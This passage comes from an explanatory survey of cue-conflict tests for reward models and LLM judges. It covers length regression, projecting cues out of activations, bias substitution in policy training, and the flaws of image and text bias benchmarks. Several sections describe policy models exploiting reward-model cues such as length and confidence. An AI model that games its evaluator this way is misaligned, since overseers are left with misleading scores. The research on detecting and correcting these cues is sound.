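None of these repairs noticeably increased the weight of substance. Length regression removed nearly all of GRM's cue weight but reversed FsfairX's, so FsfairX now penalised elaborate answers. Judged by the Hard column alone, this version of FsfairX would be the best in the table. Holding neurons fixed avoided the loss on Easy mainly because it barely changed the cue weight.

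The trade-off can carry over to the policy model. Gemma 2 9B won 58.6% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark after training on the original FsfairX's preferences, but 51.3% when length regression was applied to those preferences before training. With the benchmark's correction for length, the win rate instead rose from 55.3% to 60.6%. The drop in raw wins might reflect a bias toward long answers in the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rather than worse writing.

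In chat, the reweighted Gemma model scored 65.5% on Easy and 65.9% on Hard, so elaborate style neither helped nor hurt on average. But if style had stopped mattering on every question, both scores should have matched the 74.3% on Normal. The model may still have favoured elaborate answers on some questions and penalised them on others, with the two effects cancelling out in the average. It may also have been less accurate when comparing answers of different lengths.

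The reweighting also lowered Normal accuracy from 92.2% to 75.4%, and Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2%, on the safety questions whose wrong answer is a needless refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to about 2,100 training pairs whose rejected answer was a short refusal. The longer answer is usually better in such pairs, so correcting for length can also remove evidence about content.

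A second version set separate targets for each subject. Accuracy rose by 10.2 points on Hard and 0.6 on Normal, but fell by 5.6 points on Easy and 4.3 on RewardBench 2.

### Projecting the cue out of the activations

Fein and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and computes the score from them. The researchers collected the activations $h$ for answers with a cue and for matching answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that stands for the cue:

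$$p=\frac{\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}}\rVert}$$

They then subtracted the part of each new answer's activations that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the whole component. For example, if the only two activations were 3 and 4 and $p$ pointed along the first, the result would be 0 and 4.

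The method can correct a penalty as well as a preference. If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r=w\cdot h$, the projection changes it by $-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$. Long answers therefore lose points if the reward model favours length ($w\cdot p$ is positive) and gain points if it penalises length ($w\cdot p$ is negative).

In the tests on school mathematics, the projection narrowed the gap in score between concise and verbose correct solutions. It did so both for the older DeBERTa model, which had favoured length, and for newer models that had penalised it. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa and rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. A rise is expected when the projection removes a penalty on length.

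The projection also helped with hedging. Afterwards, every model scored the direct version higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and the hedged version higher where it hadn't. This is better than a lower average penalty, because hedging now lowers the score mainly where the evaluator can identify the correct answer.

Removing a cue at full strength ($\alpha=1$) isn't always best. In the test with confidence labels, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and success from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model. For the Llama-based one, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while $\alpha=0.5$ left it at 0.35. The Llama-based model's preference for "high" seems to have contained some real information about its chance of success.

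The repairs had little effect on ordinary accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length projection and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging projection. Fein and colleagues also tried the length projection in best-of-N selection with 64 candidates per question, and accuracy on school mathematics rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Fein and colleagues couldn't use the method to reduce endorsements of users' wrong suggestions without also reducing endorsements of right ones or causing other harm. They conclude that the direction for agreement overlaps with a useful signal. Suppose a direction $u$ helps the reward model recognise right answers, and the cosine of the angle between $u$ and $p$ is $c$. Removing $p$ leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of $u$'s length. If $c$ is 0.1, almost all of it remains, but if $c$ is 0.9, only 44% does. Agreement plausibly overlaps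 with the useful signal more than hedging does. Users are often right, so an answer that matches the user's suggestion may look much like a correct one.

### Bias substitution

Removing one cue can also push the policy model towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with a penalty for length:

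$$\text{reward} = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They ran the training four times at each of three values of $\lambda$. These are the averages without the penalty and with the strongest one:

| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=8$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
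| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. The penalty did not affect accuracy on multiple-choice questions or the tendency to give in to the user. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the repair a success.

Dropping hedges was an easy way to shorten an answer, because this reward model already penalised them. Shorter answers may also have left out working or context that helped the policy model find the right fact, which could explain part of the lost accuracy. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The length penalty may not have been needed, since the same reward model had given verbose solutions lower scores in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test.

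Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule out this kind of failure, even if it includes every answer's true quality. Their proof uses a simple example with three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds up all three, and the repair removes length from the sum. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation between length and confidence in the policy model's own answers before training, and $\rho_{LQ}$ the correlation between length and quality. The strength of the rule that keeps the policy model close to its starting point is $\beta$. Compared with training on the unrepaired reward, the repair changes average confidence and quality by

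$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}}=-\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}}=-\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta}$$

Neither correlation has to match the one in the test set. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the policy model's longer answers tend to be better, and raises confidence if its shorter answers tend to sound more confident. The same repaired reward model can therefore improve one policy model and harm another, even though its static scores are the same in both cases. The Llama results fit this pattern, although real answers have many more features.

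A second experiment used best-of-N selection to test published repairs. One repair, a form of length regression, reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models on answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. But that figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the repair, and for three of them the correlation was larger in size than before. On school mathematics, all five tended to score longer answers higher after the repair, and for the four newest the correlation was stronger than before. One reward model's accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

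An invented example shows how a correlation can vanish from the pooled data but not from the choices:

| | Length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First prompt, short answer | 100 words | 2.0 |
| First prompt, long answer | 200 words | 1.0 |
| Second prompt, short answer | 300 words | 2.5 |
| Second prompt, long answer | 400 words | 1.5 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is exactly zero. But the shorter answer scores one point higher on each prompt, so best-of-N selection would pick it every time.

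The activation projection did better in these tests and improved results for four of the five reward models, though several of the researchers who ran the tests had also developed it. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs. For 12, researchers found better results after training or selection but didn't check enough other cues to rule out substitution. For another 13, they never measured the effect on a policy model's quality. For the remaining five, quality fell in at least one setting.

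### What a retest should measure

To find out whether substance has gained weight, the first step is to repeat the test with aligned, neutral and conflict pairs. The pattern across the three shows what the repair did:

| Effect of the repair | Aligned | Neutral | Conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakens the cue | falls towards neutral | unchanged | rises towards neutral |
| Reverses the cue | falls below neutral | unchanged | rises above neutral |
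| Strengthens substance | rises | rises | rises |

The neutral pairs matter most here. If FsfairX had kept its cue weight of 1.02 while its substance weight rose from 1.14 to 2, it would have scored about 95% on Easy, 88% on Normal and 73% on Hard. Its Hard score would have been lower than with length regression, but it would have been a much better judge.

The retest needs new pairs. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to choose their training weights, so a higher Hard score on that benchmark partly reflects that choice. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. A retest would be more convincing with new questions and a different way of adding the cue, such as a template if the repair used rewrites. It should also cover other cues, especially hedging after a repair for length.

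The next step is to optimize a policy model against the repaired evaluator. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with best-of-N selection or a short training run, using at least two policy models from different families. They would measure correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user before and after the repair. Correctness scores should come from an answer key where possible, since another LLM judge might share the weakness, as GPT-4.1 did in the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues.

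They also recommend reporting whether the repair changed the spread of the scores. Doubling every score leaves rankings and accuracies unchanged, but in training it has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the policy model moves further from its starting point. Two versions of an evaluator can therefore rank every conflict pair the same way and still produce different chatbots when used in training.

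## What can a cue-conflict test not show?

A cue-conflict test measures how an evaluator responds to a chosen cue on a particular set of pairs. It can't show how often cue and quality conflict in real use, and it can't rule out that the evaluator relies on a cue nobody thought to test. Flaws in the pairs can also make the measurement wrong, as critics of the best-known cue-conflict test have argued.

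### Four faults in the image test

Kim and colleagues found four faults in the test that used objects with the texture of something else, such as a cat with the texture of an elephant.

The two cues aren't fully separate. What counts as shape and what counts as texture depends on an algorithm, and some of its "textures" still contain outlines of the object they came from. The cues also differ in strength. In one image of a keyboard covered in elephant skin, the texture hides the keyboard almost completely. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name both the shape and the texture in the test's images, they got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. People in the original experiment may therefore have strongly preferred shape partly because they couldn't make out some of the textures.

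The third fault is that the score, shape bias, is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, although it names one of the two in ten times as many images.

Finally, the networks had learned to tell 1,000 classes apart, but the test allows only 16 broad ones. If a network's first three guesses are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit isn't one of the 16, the test records "cat". With all classes allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of images on average, compared with 20% when limited to the 16.

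The revised benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue alone, either as white outlines on black or as rearranged patches of an object's surface. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The network ranks all its classes for each of $N$ images. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$, then

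$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first guess counts 1, a correct second guess 1/2 and a correct hundredth guess 1/100. Shape and texture each get their own score.

The new images are much clearer to people. Fleiss' kappa measures how far they agree with each other, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Old images: accuracy | Old: kappa | New images: accuracy | New: kappa |
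| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | 78% | 0.73 | 99% | 0.98 |
| Texture | 42% | 0.29 | 87% | 0.80 |

The comparison somewhat favors the new images, because people had to find one cue in each new image but two mixed cues in each old one.

Separate scores can change how we judge a network. One version of ResNet-50, trained to withstand tiny disturbances in its input, had a shape bias of 74% on the old test, compared with 22% for the ordinary version. But it was less sensitive to clean outlines, scoring 0.43 against the ordinary version's 0.56, so its higher shape bias didn't mean that it recognised shapes better.

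The revised images, however, no longer contain a conflict. They test how well a network can use each cue alone, but a network that uses each cue perfectly on its own might still follow texture whenever the two disagree. The results also depend on the choice of categories. When the categories were less distinctive, the benchmark no longer detected a significant effect of training methods meant to encourage the use of shape.

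### Which faults carry over to text?

Leakage affects cue-conflict tests just as much. Suppose a model has to make the wrong answer to the water question sound more confident, and writes "Every textbook confirms that water freezes at 0 degrees." The rewrite also drops the word "Fahrenheit", which makes the sentence true in Celsius. A judge that now prefers it may do so because of the changed content, not the confident tone. Human checks catch many such cases, and the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues cancels side effects that are the same in both directions. Neither helps much if the cue can't change without changing the content.

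The problem of unequal cue strength applies only partly to text tests. In the image test neither answer is the right one, so a fair measure of preference needs both cues to be equally visible. In a text test one answer is correct, and a judge shouldn't prefer a wrong sum however much padding it has. But unequal strength still prevents a fair comparison between cues. A judge that is swayed by 300 words of padding but not by one "certainly" isn't necessarily more sensitive to length than to confidence. Adding each cue in steps shows how much of it offsets the same error, but there is still no common scale for sentences of padding and degrees of confidence.

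A cue-conflict test can give the same score to judges that differ greatly in how strongly they respond to substance and length. This can happen when judges are allowed to declare ties. Suppose that out of 100 conflict pairs, one judge picks the right answer in 8, the long wrong answer in 2 and calls 90 a tie, while another picks the right answer in 80 and the wrong one in 20. If the experimenter leaves out the ties, both score 80%. The problem remains even if ties are forbidden. A judge with weights of 0.2 for both substance and length and one with weights of 2 for both get 50% of conflict pairs right, but on neutral pairs, where length favors neither answer, the first gets 55% right and the second 88%. Reporting the two weights separately, along with the ties, fully solves the problem.

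Restricting the choice to two answers matters mainly for LLM judges that compare them. The grading prompt for LLMBar, the instruction-following benchmark, didn't allow "both" or "neither". When Zeng and colleagues instead had ChatGPT rate each answer alone from 0 to 9, it gave both answers the same rating in about half or more of the pairs, so some of its forced choices may have been nearly arbitrary. GPT-4, by contrast, was about as accurate with ratings as with comparisons. A reward model's score doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the restriction can't distort it. But in best-of-N selection, the winner may be a third answer that wasn't in the test.

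A test can widen the choice by comparing several answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* has judges compare all 15 pairs among six answers to a question, in both orders, and counts contradictions, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This needs no labels, and the results correlated strongly (about 0.8) with performance on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. But a program that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, so a consistency check can supplement a conflict test but can't replace it.

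### Built pairs and real answers

Kim and colleagues worried about whether people could recognise the cues. With text, another question is whether anyone would write such answers. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues object that altering a good answer produces pairs unlike those used to train reward models. Their benchmark instead uses ordinary answers: 32 samples for each of 2,555 questions with checkable answers, and 16,038 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had voted on.

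Ordinary answers don't look odd, but the cue in them is mixed with other features. Frick and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the longer answer. On difficult prompts, it agreed with users' votes 59.8% of the time, more often than five of the reward models did. On a set of programming problems, it was right only 31% of the time. Wrong programs were evidently longer in most pairs, so natural pairs in which length conflicts with correctness are common there. But a long wrong program may also be an attempt at a harder problem, or contain a subtler mistake.

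It is best to use both built and sampled pairs. Built pairs measure the effect of the cue, and sampled pairs, sorted by which answer has more of the cue, show whether accuracy also falls when the worse answer has more. If padding lowers accuracy by ten points in the built pairs but length makes no difference in the sampled ones, the judge may be reacting to the stock sentence used as padding rather than to length.

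Neither kind shows how many errors the cue will cause in use, because that also depends on how often conflicts arise. The invented evaluator that mixed correctness with length was right 90% of the time when a tenth of its pairs were conflicts. If half of them were, it would be right 70% of the time. A developer can estimate the share of conflicts from a sample of real comparisons. But training a policy model against the evaluator may raise that share, because the policy model gets more reward by using the cue, and no fixed set of pairs can show in advance what the share will be.

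### Pairs selected because a judge failed them

Some test builders keep only the pairs that fool a particular model. Suppose two judges each get 80% of the conflict pairs right and make unrelated mistakes. If the builder keeps only the pairs that the first judge gets wrong, the first judge scores 0% on the remaining pairs, while the second still scores 80%. This selection also exaggerates the first judge's cue weight, because it removes that judge's correct answers from the conflict pairs but not from the neutral pairs.

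*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured such effects with 18 language models and four question sets. In their version of the method, simple classifiers predict each answer from one model's internal representation of the question. A program deletes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process. On MNLI, the inference task, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%; guessing would give about 33%.

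Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when its own base model was used to filter the questions, and none rose. Different filters also produced different rankings. Human annotators had agreed least on the questions that remained after filtering, so some may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Tests that people write to fool a particular model have a similar bias. On two rounds of questions written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored at chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance.

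LLMBar's adversarial pairs, which ChatGPT helped to filter, may show the same effect. ChatGPT was 3 points behind PaLM 2 on the natural pairs but 29 points behind on the adversarial ones, though LLaMA-2 did about as badly and wasn't used as a filter. Zeng and colleagues also warn of an effect in the other direction, since GPT-4 may find the plausible but useless answers easier to spot because it wrote them.

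Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models and advise against using a filter model to measure how hard the test is. Using several filters wouldn't solve the problem of contested labels, but careful checking by hand can, as the high agreement between LLMBar's annotators suggests. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) also objects that filtering can remove examples that test skills the filter model already has, even if the task requires those skills. For a cue-conflict test, it's usually better to keep the easy pairs and collect more of them, because they are part of the evidence on how much the cue matters.

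### One judge, many prompts

An LLM judge consists of a model and a grading prompt, and the same model can score quite differently with another prompt. In the LLMBar tests, the prompting method that worked best for GPT-4 overall raised its accuracy on similar instructions from the dataset by 21 points, to 85.4%, but lowered it on the useless answers by 4 points, to 72.3%. It would be hard to treat the result from any one prompt as the true measure of GPT-4's susceptibility to polish.

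A developer checking a working system can avoid the problem by testing the exact prompt it uses. Anyone making a claim about the model itself should test several prompts and report the range of results, though untested prompts could still fall outside that range. This limit mostly doesn't apply to reward models, because they score answers without grading instructions.

### When the test enters the training data

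Developers can train on a public test, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then shows little about how well a model judges new answers. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest that this takes little training. They had 21 judges compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and verbosity. They then used each dataset's labels to learn how much weight to give each attribute, without changing the judges or their ratings. On RM-Bench, weights learned from 860 labelled pairs were enough to make several judges agree almost perfectly with the labels of 286 other pairs.

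The average gain on RM-Bench is about 29 points, compared with 4 on the other 16 datasets. Cao and colleagues attribute the near-perfect agreement to the clear differences in style between RM-Bench's answers. An evaluator trained on such pairs might therefore learn which style usually wins in the benchmark without getting better at finding errors.

An evaluator that does much better on the public pairs than on equally difficult new ones has probably seen the public ones. New pairs are easy to get. Frick and colleagues can collect fresh votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, and a template that works for the freezing point of water works just as well for boiling points or capital cities. This comparison won't detect an evaluator that has trained on many conflict pairs of the same design, because that evaluator would do well on the new pairs too. To detect that kind of training, the experimenter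 has to add the cue in a different way.

### Cues that nobody suspected

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* covers 12 types of bias, more than most tests, but a judge could pass all 12 and still have a bias that wasn't tested. Some cues don't have a name, such as the style of a particular language model, which is made up of many habits. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can be biased towards such a style.

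JudgeProfile approaches the problem from the other end, by starting with a judge's verdicts and looking for what predicts them. Each judge first picks the better answer in a pair. Then, in a separate request for each of the 87 attributes, it decides which answer has more of that attribute. It does this in both orders, and the analysis counts only ratings that stay the same. Let $d_k$ be 1 if answer A has more of attribute $k$, −1 if answer B has more and 0 if the ratings settle nothing. The method then fits

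$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma\Big(b_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_k d_k\Big)$$

where $b_0$ is a constant and $w_k$ is the weight of attribute $k$. Over about 50,000 pairs, the fitted weights predicted roughly 82% of the judges' choices. The weights were similar when Cao and colleagues fitted them to separate halves of the data, but they differed a good deal between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Few people would have put empathy at the top of a list of cues to test.

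A large weight is a reason to suspect that an attribute influences the judge, but it doesn't prove it. For example, a judge might always pick the longer answer, and the warmer answer might also be the longer one in 80% of pairs. If the list of attributes includes warmth but not length, warmth gets a weight of $\operatorname{logit}(0.8) \approx 1.39$, even though it has no effect on the judge. JudgeProfile's list includes verbosity, but no list can include every attribute. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. They also note that the formula adds up the attributes, whereas a judge may weigh them differently from question to question.

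The ratings can be circular too, because they come from the judges. A judge that prefers an answer for its tone may also rate it as more correct. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which final answer was more correct only 66% of the time. The lower agreement could arise because ratings of correctness partly follow the overall preference, or because correctness is harder to rate.

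A correlation between a feature and the label also doesn't show whether the feature is a superficial cue or part of what makes a response good. When *UNMASK* searched the safety questions of RewardBench 2, the strongest predictor of the label was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161. But refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so an evaluator that rewards refusals there may be judging correctly.

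A conflict test can settle such cases. For empathy, the wrong answer might be "I know these scales are confusing, so it's good that you asked. The freezing point of water is 0 degrees Fahrenheit", and the right answer would be "The freezing point of water is 32 degrees Fahrenheit". Adding an empathetic right answer, a plain wrong answer and a placebo shows whether empathy changes the verdict when the facts stay the same.

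Some systems combine the search with a test. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven known biases and has a large model write them into wrong answers. It collects the judge's mistakes, has the judge explain them at length, and has the large model name any new biases it finds in the explanations. It then tests each candidate by adding it to the wrong answers in JudgeBench, and keeps it if the judge's error rate rises. This produced 14 to 48 biases for each of seven small judges, and these raised the error rate by 6.9 points on average.

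Lai and colleagues checked that longer text and altered answers didn't explain the effects, but they count a candidate as a bias if it raises the error rate at all. A candidate with no real effect would do so about half the time by chance, so about 20 of 40 such candidates could pass. The weakest judge, which was already wrong on 48.6% of pairs, had the most candidates counted as biases. A stricter rule would require a clear effect on new questions that is larger than the effect of a paraphrase. The search may also miss cues that judges don't mention, and the experiments with author labels suggest there are many.

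He and colleagues do not rely on the evaluator's own explanations, since a reward model gives none. Their system used 50 pairs scored by one reward model to find six suspected cues that held up in a test with edited answers. One was "quantified uncertainty", which most lists of cues would have left out. But no search can make the list complete, so a pass applies only to the cues tested.

### What a report should state

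A reader needs enough detail to repeat the test and to see how far the result reaches. The example below is an invented test of padding with an LLM judge:

| What to state | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluator | exact model version, temperature and full grading prompt; ties allowed |
| Questions and cue | 200 easy factual questions; one padding sentence of 22 words, added by template |
| Selection | 230 questions written, 30 dropped because readers missed the error; no model's verdicts used |
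| Human checks | three readers per pair; how often they agreed on which answer was right and whether the padding added content |
| Accuracy | aligned 84%, neutral 80%, conflict 76%; drop from neutral to conflict 4 points (95% interval 0.7 to 7.3) |
| Weights | substance 1.39, padding 0.25 |
| Changed verdicts | 6% with padding, 4% with a paraphrase of similar size, 3% on repetition |
| Order and ties | 5% of verdicts changed with the order of the answers; 2% were ties, counted as errors |
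| Possible exposure | questions new and unpublished; judge's training data unknown |
| Conflicts in use | the longer answer was wrong in 12% of 500 real comparisons |

If the test covers several kinds of question, the report should give the results for each. Frick and colleagues trained nine chatbots, each on the choices of a different reward model, and had people vote on the resulting chatbots. A reward model's score in its worst category predicted those votes better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area. However, nine reward models is a small sample.

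Conclusions from a cue-conflict test should be limited to the conditions tested. The invented results would support the claim that this judge, with this prompt, gives a little weight to a stock sentence of padding on easy factual questions. They wouldn't rule out a length bias on harder questions, where the judge may not detect the error.
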